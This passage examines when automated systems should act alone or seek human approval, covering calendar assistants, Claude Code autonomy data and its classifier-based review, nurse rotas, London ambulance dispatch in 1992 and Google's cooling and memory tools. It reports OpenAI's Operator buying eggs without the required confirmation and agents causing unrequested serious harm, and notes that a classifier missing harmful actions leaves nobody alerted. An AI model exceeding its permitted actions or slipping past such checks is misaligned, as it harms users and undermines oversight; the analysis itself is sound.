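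Scerri and colleagues trace the director's cancelled meeting to a decision tree that had generalised too far from its training examples. The time limit was flawed because it gave the assistants exactly the decisions they had learned not to make, and did so when users were hard to reach, perhaps because they were travelling or already in another meeting. The 50 delays added up to about four hours. Each followed a rule that the assistant had learned correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else and the number of earlier delays.

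The redesigned assistants planned a sequence of steps, such as asking, waiting, postponing the meeting, asking again and then deciding. They compared sequences by how good the user's decision and their own would probably be, how likely the user was to answer by a given time, how much waiting would burden the other people, and how much disruption it would cause to gain more time.

An example shows why a fixed limit fails. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, and there is a 40% chance that she answers in any five-minute period. Keeping colleagues waiting subtracts a total of 1 after five minutes, 3 after ten, 7 after fifteen and 15 after twenty. The assistant's own decision is worth 2 on average for a routine meeting, but −8 for an important one that it might wrongly cancel.

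| Minutes before the assistant decides alone | Routine meeting | Important meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −8.0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | −1.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Ten minutes is best for the routine meeting and fifteen for the important one. For the important meeting, five minutes is worse than doing nothing, if doing nothing is worth zero. The assistant can also announce at the start that the meeting will begin fifteen minutes late. If this carries a penalty of 3 but lets colleagues get on with other work, the value for the important meeting rises to 3.1. The real system made such comparisons with a Markov decision process, a method for planning several steps ahead when their results are uncertain. Because it plans ahead, it can choose one long delay over several short ones.

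The new assistants ran for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. Scerri and colleagues call these decisions consistently sensible, which is encouraging but not independent evidence, since they built the system and used it themselves. Users also wanted more direct control, so the developers let them forbid or require particular actions. Such limits are useful because the assistants' calculations can go wrong if they misjudge how bad an outcome would be. A user may know, for example, that a meeting matters far more than its calendar entry suggests.

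Publishing the clinic's rota at noon on Wednesday unless the manager objects works like the five-minute limit, but with a longer wait. If she hasn't answered by noon, the software could allow more time by publishing only Monday and Tuesday and asking her deputy about the rest. It could hold back the rota for a week with a public holiday until somebody has approved it.

### What experienced users delegate

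AI agents now raise the same choice on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the assistant asked before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The paper also measured interruptions per turn, a turn being one stretch of work between the user's message and the assistant's next stop. People who had used the assistant about ten times interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%.

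Anthropic takes this as a sign that trust accumulates and people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. The figures fit that account but also fit others. Manual approval was the default, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the setting. Later sessions also used newer models, so people may have relied on the assistant more because it had become more reliable.

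Selection could produce the same rise without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose cautious people use automatic approval in 10% of their sessions and keen people in 50%. If three quarters of newcomers are cautious, the average is 20%. If most of the cautious people then quit, so that three quarters of those who remain are keen, the average rises to 40%. The actual figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and is unlikely to resemble the typical newcomer. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would remove this problem, but not the effects of new models or of a default that people are slow to change.

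The rise in interruptions is also hard to explain by the change in approval settings alone. People would have to interrupt in about 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it, which seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in, or may be attempting harder tasks.

The number of interruptions also does not measure how many errors users catch. In a large sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they do so to correct or inform the assistant in about 3% of turns. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report by The Decoder, points out that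 even experienced users leave more than 90% of the work uninterrupted. To judge whether they rely on the assistant too much, we would need to know how much of the uninterrupted work was wrong.

Knowledge of the subject may explain some delegation better than trust does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. The assistant took about five actions in response to a typical prompt from a novice and about twelve in response to one from an expert. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and other differences, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top, so most of the raw gap has other causes. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, which suggests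 that at least some of the extra delegation was justified.

In the same sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. This divides authority by the type of decision, rather than having people approve every step or none. A manager could similarly decide how many nurses each shift needs and whose turn it is for a weekend off, then let the software assign the shifts. She would still need some way to check that the finished rota followed her decisions.

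The assistant also stops on its own to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Training shapes when an AI model asks, so nobody can look up its threshold for asking the way they could look up LookOut's. Anthropic warns that its assistant may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

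Anthropic also looked at about a million actions by agents that its customers had built with its models. An AI model judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about 8 times in 1,000 actions, which is few enough that people might well read each question. But the agent would have to recognise those actions in advance, and it wouldn't ask before reversible actions that can do harm, such as reading a private file.

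### A new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. An automated classifier now reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer route or asks the user. In October, the company announced it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. People who had already chosen a different default could keep it.

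If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the assistant can't make progress, the software goes back to asking for manual approval. Suppose the classifier blocks 1% of ordinary actions at random. A run of three blocks would then start about once in a million actions, so in practice this limit detects an assistant that keeps trying things it shouldn't. Twenty blocks would take about 2,000 actions, so a very long but ordinary session could also reach the second limit.

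Repeated blocks are a sensible reason to bring in a person, because the requests that person sees are more likely than usual to be bad, which should make the bad ones easier to catch. The person may have been away for hours by then, but a programming task can usually wait, unlike a meeting with people already in the room. The rule's main weakness is that it counts only the actions the classifier blocks. If the classifier labels a series of harmful actions as harmless, the count stays at zero and nobody is asked.

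Besides its test of approval prompts, Anthropic supports the change with data from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But people chose their own settings and may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in sessions with automated review, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if the risk were the same.

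The new default was stricter for many users. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks turned off, and about half of command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands through. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Automated review adds a check for these users and suspends their broadest rules while it is on. But users who used to read every prompt carefully lose a check unless they change the setting back. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

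The new default also makes later usage figures harder to interpret. Before August, people had to choose to turn on automatic approval. Now they may be using automated review because they trust it or because they never opened the settings. Switching back to manual approval is clearer evidence of how much someone trusts the system, especially if it happens just after something has gone wrong.

In its February study, Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the evidence on inattentive approval gives it some support. The usage data don't show that watching an assistant and interrupting it catches more errors than approving each action, which is a reason to test both methods before requiring either.

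### Permission by type of action

OpenAI's agents have relied on user approval for certain actions. The company designed Operator, an earlier agent that used websites for people, to ask before doing anything significant or irreversible, including making a purchase. According to the NZ Herald, Operator bought eggs without asking, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. An agent that has to judge for itself whether an action is significant can fail this way, because the misjudgement that leads it to make a wrong purchase also keeps it from asking first.

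OpenAI's current personal agents, called dots, let users set custom rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Users can also review a dot's work and pause it at any time (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). When nobody is using a dot, it looks for ways to help, using tools that can read information but not change it (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication and prepared the invoice. It did not need permission for each step of reading and drafting, but it needed his approval before it sent the invoice.

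OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out a similar scale for apps that people connect to the company's chatbot:

- Always ask, even before reading.
- Read freely, but ask before making changes.
- Take low-risk actions freely. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or the software may refuse them.
- Take all supported actions without asking.

The last level isn't available as the standard setting for a whole account, though it may be available for a single app. Riskier actions can include sending messages, editing or deleting files, changing who has access to something, buying things and sharing sensitive information.

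These settings depend only on how much harm an action could do, while Horvitz's rule also considers the probability that the user wants it. Under the second setting, the software may ask the same question before sending an email the user has just dictated and told it to send as before sending a reply it has only guessed she wants. The first question is nearly always a waste of her time, and after many like it she learns to approve the second without reading it. Maes and Kozierok's thresholds avoided this by combining the type of action with the program's confidence, although their measure of confidence was crude.

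Users can also change the setting from inside an approval prompt. One button that may appear approves the current action and allows future low-risk actions through the same connected account. This is convenient, but it lets a person move from recommendation to automatic action after seeing a single proposal, when she mainly wants to dismiss the prompt. The software could instead wait until she had approved fifty such actions, then show her how each had turned out before offering the change, much as Kozierok and Maes meant to show users a graph before they set the thresholds.

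## Staff scheduling and emergency dispatch in practice

A calendar assistant acts for the person who approves its suggestions, but a staff rota also binds people who never saw the draft, and dispatch software affects how long patients wait for an ambulance. Whoever approves a proposed rota or dispatch may lack the information needed to spot a mistake, and may never hear about its effects.

### Many good rotas

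Scheduling software searches for the rota with the lowest total penalty among those that satisfy fixed rules. The rules might require a senior nurse on every night shift and forbid work during leave. The penalties cover things the clinic dislikes but can accept, such as overtime and refused requests. Someone has to set the size of each penalty, and that choice can determine which rota the software selects. Suppose rota A leaves one shift a nurse short and uses 4 hours of overtime, while rota B fills every shift but uses 14 hours. If the clinic treats a missing nurse as equal to 8 hours of overtime, A's penalty is 12 and B's is 14, so the software selects A. If the clinic treats a missing nurse as equal to 12 hours, A's penalty rises to 16 and the software selects B.

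Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) note in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* that scheduling experts can readily list what they consider but find it harder to explain how they weigh it. Their software for a labour ward therefore learned from more than 3,000 decisions that seven nurses made in a simulation. Software trained this way copies the nurses' priorities, including any bad ones.

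Even with agreed penalties, many rotas can be equally good. If a week contains ten pairs of shifts that two equally qualified nurses could exchange without affecting anything else, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally good versions of it. The manager and the software could both produce excellent rotas that almost never match. A clinic running a silent trial therefore can't score the software by how often its drafts match the manager's. It could instead ask another experienced scheduler to improve each draft by fixing a broken rule or reducing one penalty without raising another. If the scheduler can't, the draft isn't wrong, even if the manager would have chosen differently.

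### What managers know

That test works only for information that somebody has written down. The manager may have promised a nurse Christmas off in return for working Easter, or noticed that a colleague just back from sick leave still can't lift patients. A rota can satisfy every rule in the software without taking facts like these into account.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested what happens when an organisation assigns work without using what its managers know. Analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency prepare cases against firms, and a case expires if it takes too long. In 2023, the agency gave 56 randomly chosen analysts lists of cases from an algorithm, while managers went on assigning cases to another 39. The algorithm used each case's complexity, deadline and expected working time to fill the analysts' available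 hours. The agency generated a hundred allocations and used the one with the highest projected productivity. Managers had no say in these lists, so the agency went straight to automatic assignment.

Analysts whose managers chose their cases finished about 40% of them by the end of the year. The algorithm's assignments had the highest projected productivity, but they lowered this share by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 10-point fall to practically no change. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so the managers' analysts don't seem to have finished more cases by doing worse work.

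Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that managers matched complex cases to experienced analysts and that the algorithm undid this matching. That is plausible, but the comparison put the algorithm at a disadvantage. When the agency ran it, about a third of the analysts had not yet been hired, so newcomers received lists that were not tailored to any particular analyst. The managers also had fewer people to assign than usual and may have thought harder about each one.

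The same experiment also tested software that left managers in charge, by adding a suggested completion date to randomly chosen cases. The suggestions raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mainly among cases that managers had assigned, although this estimate is about as uncertain as the other one. The experiment didn't test an algorithm whose assignments managers could change. That would have shown the agency which assignments managers objected to before it removed their authority.

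Many shops already let managers override their scheduling tools. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies how store managers work with a tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) presents overriding the tool as a way for managers to raise their stores' labour productivity. The benefit of an override is hard to measure because managers don't override at random. A manager may step in because a road closure is about to hurt sales, so even a good override can be followed by a bad week. A retailer could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which stores allow overrides.

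A clinic deciding whether to automate scheduling needs to know why its manager overrides the software as well as how often. Suppose she changes 18 of 100 draft schedules, 6 because the software used its data badly and 12 because she knew something that wasn't in the data. A better algorithm could fix the first 6, but the other 12 mistakes would be published once scheduling was automatic, unless the clinic found a way to record what she knew. Asking her for a one-line reason with each change would separate the two groups. It would also let a colleague notice if the changes based on her own knowledge mostly favored nurses she liked.

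Some managers know more about their staff than others. *Rapport in Organizations*, a study of fast-food stores, found better communication where managers and workers were mostly of the same gender. After the stores adopted a delivery platform, these stores moved workers between shifts more and gained nearly three times as much in sales as stores where mostly male managers supervised mostly female workers. The study also suggests that female managers were generally more aware of workers' scheduling constraints. So a clinic can't assume that a manager who approves a rota is drawing on private knowledge of her nurses, especially if she is new or they avoid talking to her.

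### Good and bad advice on a labour ward

Gombolay and colleagues tested their software on 24 doctors and nurses, none of whom had helped to train it. Each participant ran a simulated labour ward for four ten-minute rounds, each covering four hours of ward time. The software recommended a nurse or a room for a patient, and the participant accepted or rejected the advice. The advice came from a small humanoid robot in half the rounds and from a computer in the other half, which made no significant difference to the overall error rates.

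In two of the four rounds, the software was designed to give bad advice. Some of this was impossible to follow, such as putting a patient in an occupied room. The rest was possible but poor, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who already had several when a colleague had none. Participants rejected 371 of 418 bad recommendations, a catch rate of 89%, and accepted 364 of 411 good ones, an underreliance rate of 11%. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) reports almost the same rates for 15 labour nurses who used the same simulation, though the two groups may include some of the same people.

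These results are much better than those of most studies of approval. The participants were experts and could see the state of the ward on the screen. But half the advice was bad, which gave them good reason to be suspicious, and impossible advice is easy to reject. If the two kinds of bad advice were equally common and participants caught all the impossible recommendations, they caught about 78% of the poor but possible ones. A manager whose software is wrong once in ten weeks, in ways that break no rule, will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

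The experiment also gives some evidence on whether good advice makes people careless. Half the participants had two rounds of good advice followed by two of bad, and the other half had the reverse. These are the combined counts for the robot and the computer:

| When people met this kind of advice | Bad advice accepted | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the session | 14 of 99 (14%) | 15 of 97 (15%) |
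| Second round | 9 of 112 (8%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| Third round, after two of the opposite kind | 16 of 100 (16%) | 16 of 106 (15%) |
| Fourth round | 8 of 107 (7%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |

Gombolay and colleagues emphasise that people made more mistakes with the computer's advice just after its quality changed. For bad advice, for example, they compare the third round, which followed two rounds of good advice, with the second, which followed a round of bad advice. Comparing the third round with the first seems fairer, because in both rounds people were getting bad advice for the first time. On that comparison, two rounds of good advice did almost no harm. Practice may have hidden some of the harm, since people in the third round had used the simulation for longer and should have made fewer mistakes. Two rounds also contained only about 17 recommendations, far fewer than a nurse would see in months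 of real use.

Participants also trusted the software more when it performed well, rating it 5.2 on a seven-point scale after good rounds and 3.2 after bad ones. In the colour-judging experiments described earlier, trust often failed to follow an aid's reliability, but those participants could barely judge the images themselves. An expert who can evaluate each recommendation can judge the software's quality without a long record of its performance.

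The team then tried the robot on a real ward for three hours. Staff asked it ten questions, and three attempts failed because of background noise. The robot had to read the ward's handwritten whiteboard. In tests it identified nurses' names correctly about 84% of the time, so staff confirmed what it had read to keep it from basing its advice on errors.

### London, October 1992

The London Ambulance Service had no such safeguard when it switched to computerised dispatch. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes what went wrong. The service had about 300 emergency ambulances and received up to 1,600 emergency calls a day. Before the switch, call takers wrote the details on paper forms, which a conveyor belt carried across the control room. Each of the three divisions had an allocator who kept track of its vehicles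 from written notes and chose an ambulance for each call. Colleagues then sent the ambulance by telephone or radio.

The new system tracked the ambulances automatically. Crews pressed buttons on a terminal in the vehicle to report whether they were free, and the computer proposed the nearest available ambulance for each call. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and dispatch the ambulance. A specialist allocator would choose an ambulance only in the remaining cases.

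Managers planned to switch from paper to the complete system in one step on 8 January 1992, five months after signing the software contract. Consultants had advised them to allow 19 months even for a ready-made package, and some suppliers had offered to deliver the system in phases. The software wasn't ready by January, so the service began using parts of it instead.

| Period | Who chose the ambulance | How staff could correct mistakes |
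|---|---|---|
| From January 1992 | Allocators, using printed call details | Paper records, telephone and radio |
| Later months, varying by division | Allocators, with the computer's vehicle locations | Updating records by hand and overriding proposals |
| 26 October to the afternoon of 27 October | Call takers accepting proposals, or allocators if no ambulance was within 11 minutes | On-screen messages, with no paper backup |
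| Afternoon of 27 October to 4 November | Staff, after contacting the station nearest the incident | Printed details, telephone and radio |

The trials before October revealed many problems. An error in a formula made the system miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Messages from crews arrived late when the radio channels were busy, and the software sometimes failed to propose the nearest available ambulance. Staff worked around these faults because an allocator, a radio operator and a dispatcher sat together and could correct a vehicle's record or choose another ambulance.

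At 7 a.m. on 26 October, the service removed the paper, rearranged the control room, merged the three divisions and separated the allocators from the radio operators. It also told staff to use only the computer's proposals and to minimise voice contact. The inquiry found that the computer worked as it had before. Technically, this was still a recommendation stage, since somebody had to accept each proposal. But call takers had no independent record of where the ambulances were, so they could hardly tell a bad proposal from a good one.

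Staff coped while there were few calls. As the number rose, wrong records led the computer to propose distant ambulances or to send several to the same incident. That left fewer ambulances for the next call, and the computer took longer to search for them. Each discrepancy also produced a message for staff to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, which slowed the system further and pushed older ones off the top of the screen. At one point, staff cleared the queue to speed up the system, which probably left more calls without an ambulance. Patients rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and the average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes. Crews who arrived late faced angry members of the public. Frustration may have led some crews to press the wrong buttons or take a different vehicle, which made the records even less accurate.

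A simple calculation shows how removing corrections can have this effect even if the software stays the same. Suppose 5% of the correct vehicle records go wrong every hour. If staff fix 45% of the wrong ones each hour, the share of wrong records settles at

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 10%

If staff can fix only 5% an hour, the share passes 30% after seven hours and keeps climbing towards 50%. This calculation leaves out the wrong records that bad allocations create, so the real decline could be faster.

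The same problem can affect any recommendation stage. While people correct the data, the software's later proposals use their corrections, so its record looks better than it would without them. The ambulance service could have tested for this with a silent trial, running a second copy of the software on uncorrected data and comparing its proposals with the allocators' choices. A clinic could do the same by giving a copy of its rota software only the leave calendar, without the changes the manager makes each Monday.

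### What staging could have prevented

The service did introduce its system in stages, though only because it had missed its deadline, and the stages exposed many of the faults. But it had no criterion for halting the move to the next stage. On 26 October, the system had 81 known problems outstanding, of which the service classified 2 as severely degrading its operations and 44 as reducing its quality for patients. In March, the service's systems manager had reported almost daily failures in the communications software and asked for a test of the whole network under load, but the report never reached the board. Another six months in which the system only made recommendations wouldn't have helped much if managers could still ignore what they learned.

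Smaller steps would have helped. The service could have let call takers accept proposals in one division while keeping its paper records, radio contact and seating plan. If response times had worsened, managers would have had fewer possible causes to check, and the other two divisions would have carried on as usual. Making all the changes on one morning made the cause harder to identify. After the failure, the service returned to its earlier, partly manual method, which worked reasonably well for a week. The service also put more call takers on each shift, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the final step caused much of the failure.

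Staging would not have fixed every problem. A trial in one division can't show whether the radio network can carry messages for all of London, so the network would still have needed a load test. Staff had also trained so far ahead of the original launch that many had forgotten what they learned, and adding stages without retraining them would have made this worse.

The computer failed completely on 4 November because of an ordinary software fault. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out. The memory ran out shortly after 2 a.m., and nobody had tested whether the backup would work with the partly manual method. Staff still knew how to work by hand, though, and they went back to paper after checking the voice recordings to account for every call. There was little disruption at that quiet hour.

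The inquiry recommended a replacement in three phases and expected the complete system to take up to four years. The service would first restore computerised call taking and print the details for allocators. Next, it would give allocators reliable vehicle locations but let them choose which vehicle to send. In the third phase, it would send instructions directly to ambulances and test the computer's proposals as suggestions to allocators. Call takers could act on the proposals only after there was "total confidence" in them. The inquiry attached no number to that phrase, so managers under pressure could have decided they were confident enough.

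The government put more money into the service as it recovered, including a further £14.8 million for 1994–95 (Hansard, 1994). According to BTW Media, later research on the recovery pointed to user involvement, prototypes, thorough testing and simple phased introduction. Since the service changed all of these together, its recovery supports the general approach but can't show how much the phasing contributed. A later system still needed a backup. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) covers another failure, 24 years after the inquiry.

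### Complaints and swaps as error reports

Patients and crews had been telling the service that something was wrong, but managers misread the signs and counted calls about late ambulances as demand. The service carried fewer patients on 26 and 27 October than on an average October day, and the inquiry found that call numbers were only 6% above average after allowing for repeat calls. Many of the extra calls came from people asking why their ambulance hadn't arrived. Managers said the two days had been unusually busy, and Hansard (1992) records the Health Secretary blaming "exceptional circumstances".

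Crews complained that the computer sent them farther and farther from their home stations, and that they could no longer choose which vehicle should go. These complaints were partly about working conditions, but long journeys were also a sign that the computer had failed to identify closer ambulances. Managers constantly blamed crews for misusing the equipment on purpose. The inquiry found no direct evidence of deliberate misuse and thought it could have been only one of many causes.

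The instruction to keep voice contact to a minimum made these errors harder to see. Crews had used the radio to sort out wrong and duplicate allocations, which now went uncorrected. At the same time, more dispatch messages reached ambulances electronically, which looked like progress.

Nurses face a similar problem when a rota contains a mistake. The manager may see a fully staffed week, while one nurse sees that she finishes a night shift at eight and starts a training day at nine. If she phones a friend and swaps the shift, the manager may never hear about the mistake. Retail workers can face this problem repeatedly. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* describes how many employers use algorithms that frequently change staff schedules. Each change can improve the staffing figures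 while workers have to rearrange their childcare.

The clinic could ask nurses to enter swaps in the software and pick a reason, so that the manager can tell scheduling errors, such as a shift assigned during a nurse's leave, from swaps made for personal reasons, such as a sister's visit. Entering swaps also keeps the software's records accurate, so the next rota doesn't assume that a nurse worked a weekend she gave away. If nurses swapped three shifts a week when the manager wrote the rotas and swap five now, somebody should look into the difference, even if no reasons were recorded.

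The clinic can also use nurses' reports to estimate how many errors the manager misses. Suppose it sends each draft to the nurses and the manager at the same time, and they check it separately. Over several months, the manager finds 12 errors and the nurses find 10, with 6 appearing on both lists. The manager finds 6 of the nurses' 10, so her estimated catch rate is 60%. If the 12 errors she finds are 60% of the total, there are about 20. The two lists contain 16 different errors, which leaves about 4 that nobody notices.

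This method doesn't require planting any errors, but it's imprecise with such small numbers. A result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a catch rate from 26% to 88%. The method also assumes that an error the nurses find is no easier or harder than average for the manager to find. An empty shift is obvious to everyone, which would make her catch rate look too high. If her deputy made a promise that was then broken, the error may be obvious only to the nurse who received the promise, and the manager's rate would look too low.

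Not everybody complains. A nurse on a temporary contract may accept a bad shift that a senior colleague would refuse, and software that learns from complaints could then give her more bad shifts. The clinic could guard against this by asking a few randomly chosen nurses each month whether their last rota contained a mistake, and comparing their answers with the complaints it received. It should also check who works the unpopular shifts. Managers can be unfair too. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which workers considered assignments from an algorithm fairer than those from a person, and became more productive.

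## Allocating stock, computing power, energy and public services

Organisations use software to help set the cooling in data centres and to help decide whether a social worker should visit a family. A recommendation stage can teach people much more about the first decision than about the second. An operator who chooses a bad cooling setting can see the result within the hour and change the setting back, but a social worker who wrongly decides not to visit a family may not find out for years, if at all.

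| Decision | When a mistake usually becomes visible | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling a data centre | Within minutes or hours | Yes, at the next adjustment |
| Giving a program memory | Within minutes or days | Usually, by restarting it |
| Choosing which stores stock a part | After weeks or months | Yes, at some cost |
| Investigating a report of child abuse | After months or years, or never | Not if the child has come to harm |
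| Billing someone for overpaid benefits | When the person manages to dispute it | The money, but not the distress |

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google moved its cooling software from recommending to acting, and engineers published results at both stages. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described the first version, which recommended settings for equipment such as pumps and chillers. Google's AI company DeepMind had trained neural networks on old sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation wouldn't push the data centre past its operating limits.

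The engineers tested the system by turning its recommendations on and off in a working data centre. Efficiency improved almost as soon as the recommendations went on and worsened as soon as they went off. With the recommendations on, the site used 40% less energy for cooling. The test is persuasive because the building and the weather stayed much the same while the recommendations changed. A clinic couldn't test its rota software this way by turning it off for an afternoon. Evans and Gao show only one typical day, though, and don't say how many days of testing produced the 40%.

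By 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators suggested this. The recommendations had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but took too much effort to carry out. The new version reads thousands of sensors and chooses new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spent two minutes approving each choice would need almost ten hours a day.

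Google replaced operators' approval with eight safety mechanisms. The software discards actions when it has low confidence in them, and checks the rest against limits that the operators have set. The data centre's own control system then checks them again. If the software breaches a limit, the system automatically falls back to a neutral state without sudden changes. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time and return the site to its conventional rules.

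The operators went from judging each setting to deciding the range of settings the software may use. They also don't have to run the cooling by hand when the software fails, because the neutral state and the conventional rules serve as backups. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people often coped badly after a breakdown because they had lost practice or lost track of the situation. A tested automatic fallback avoids much of this problem, though somebody still has to keep the rules up to date.

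The energy savings were 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. They were smaller than the 40% from 2016 partly because Google had narrowed the range of permitted settings, giving up some savings for safety. The 40% was also a reduction in energy used for cooling, whereas the later figures were reductions in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with past performance.

Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional training data, but the seasons also changed during the nine months, and one operator was impressed that the software had learned to exploit cold weather. Another on-off test would have helped separate the effect of the additional data from the effect of winter weather. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often operators took back control or how often the local system rejected an action.

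Fast feedback makes it easy to collect a long record, but the record can lack variety. At 288 decisions a day, the software could complete the run of 299 discussed earlier in just over a day. Those decisions would all be made in the same day's weather, so they would not show how the software performs in a heatwave.

### Memory for thousands of programs

Google also automated a decision that its own engineers used to make. Anyone running a program on its internal computers had to state how much memory the program could use. The system might kill part of a program if the limit was too low, so most people asked for more than they needed, and the extra memory sat idle.

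Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe software that sets these limits from each program's recent use. Programs under Autopilot left 23% of their memory allowance unused, compared with 46% for programs with manual limits. That comparison may overstate Autopilot's benefit, since engineers with predictable programs may have been more willing to adopt it. A before-and-after comparison of 500 programs is better evidence. These programs ran out of memory on 348 of about 15,000 program-days in the month before they moved to Autopilot, and on 48 in the month after.

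The number of failures doesn't fully measure the harm. One version of Google's Autopilot caused 0.013 failures per task per day, and another only 0.002. But in one analysis, the version with more failures had fewer days on which a program lost a large share of its tasks, 98 compared with 131. Many of Google's programs run as several interchangeable copies, so if one copy fails, the others take over its work. The first version was designed to take risks with programs that could tolerate failures.

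New versions of Autopilot go through their own staged introduction:

1. Engineers simulate the new version on old records.
2. It runs alongside the current version on live programs, but only logs its recommendations. This is a silent trial.
3. It sets real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster of machines.
4. It spreads cluster by cluster, with gaps of several hours in which engineers can reverse the change.

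At the first two steps, the engineers check the programs with the worst results as well as the averages, and this has exposed bugs. At the third, a complete failure would probably not be a disaster, because other clusters have room for the work. Google had already paid for that spare capacity and designed its programs to survive the loss of a machine. Its mistakes with memory are reversible largely because of those decisions, and a company that hadn't made them couldn't safely copy the rollout.

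None of the four steps requires the program's owner to approve each limit, and adding such a step would probably have been impractical. In a sample of 10,000 programs with manual limits, people made 334 changes in a month. Rzadca and colleagues estimate that each change takes half an hour, which adds up to 167 hours. Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times as often. If it made 300 times as many changes, approving them with the same care would take about 50,000 hours a month, the work of roughly 300 people.

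Google's standard dashboard displayed the memory limits Autopilot would have set, even for programs that weren't using it, next to the memory each program actually used. An owner could see how Autopilot would have handled a busy Monday or a new version of the program without having to approve anything. The owner learns more this way than from a silent trial, and the process is less tiring than a recommendation stage. It works because the program's actual memory use soon appears on the same graph as the proposed limit. A manager shown a rota that the nurses never worked would have no such measurement to compare it with.

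Google then made Autopilot the default for new programs and for existing small ones, after warning their owners and letting them opt out. There was almost no backlash. Rzadca and colleagues discuss this under the heading of winning users' trust, but the lack of complaints doesn't show that users trusted Autopilot, since they may have kept the default because they didn't care enough to change it.

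Once software acts by itself, people may also blame it for faults it didn't cause. After one team's program moved to Autopilot, it kept running out of memory, and the team blamed the new limits. Weeks later, the team found a bug in its own code that the old, generous limits had hidden.

Similar tools outside Google let users choose how much authority to give them. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has a tool for adjusting memory that borrowed its method from Autopilot. *Sig-Autoscaling Deep Dive* (Malinowska and Chyłek, 2019) lists three settings for it. "Off" produces recommendations without applying them, "Initial" applies them only when part of a program starts, and "Auto" can also restart running parts to apply new ones. The software company Xano has an unrelated product, also called Autopilot, that adjusts how many copies of a program run. Its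 automatic mode is off by default, and customers can try it on a few programs first. Even in automatic mode, it suggests but does not apply changes that Xano thinks an operator should make.

### Which products need a merchant

Feedback on stock decisions takes longer, and some of it never arrives. If a retailer stops stocking a car part, it won't learn how many it would have sold. A log of the merchants' decisions therefore can't show whether they were right to overrule the software.

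Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment at a chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software marked parts for removal from stores. For each part in the experiment, the chain followed the software in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and let merchants override it in the others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

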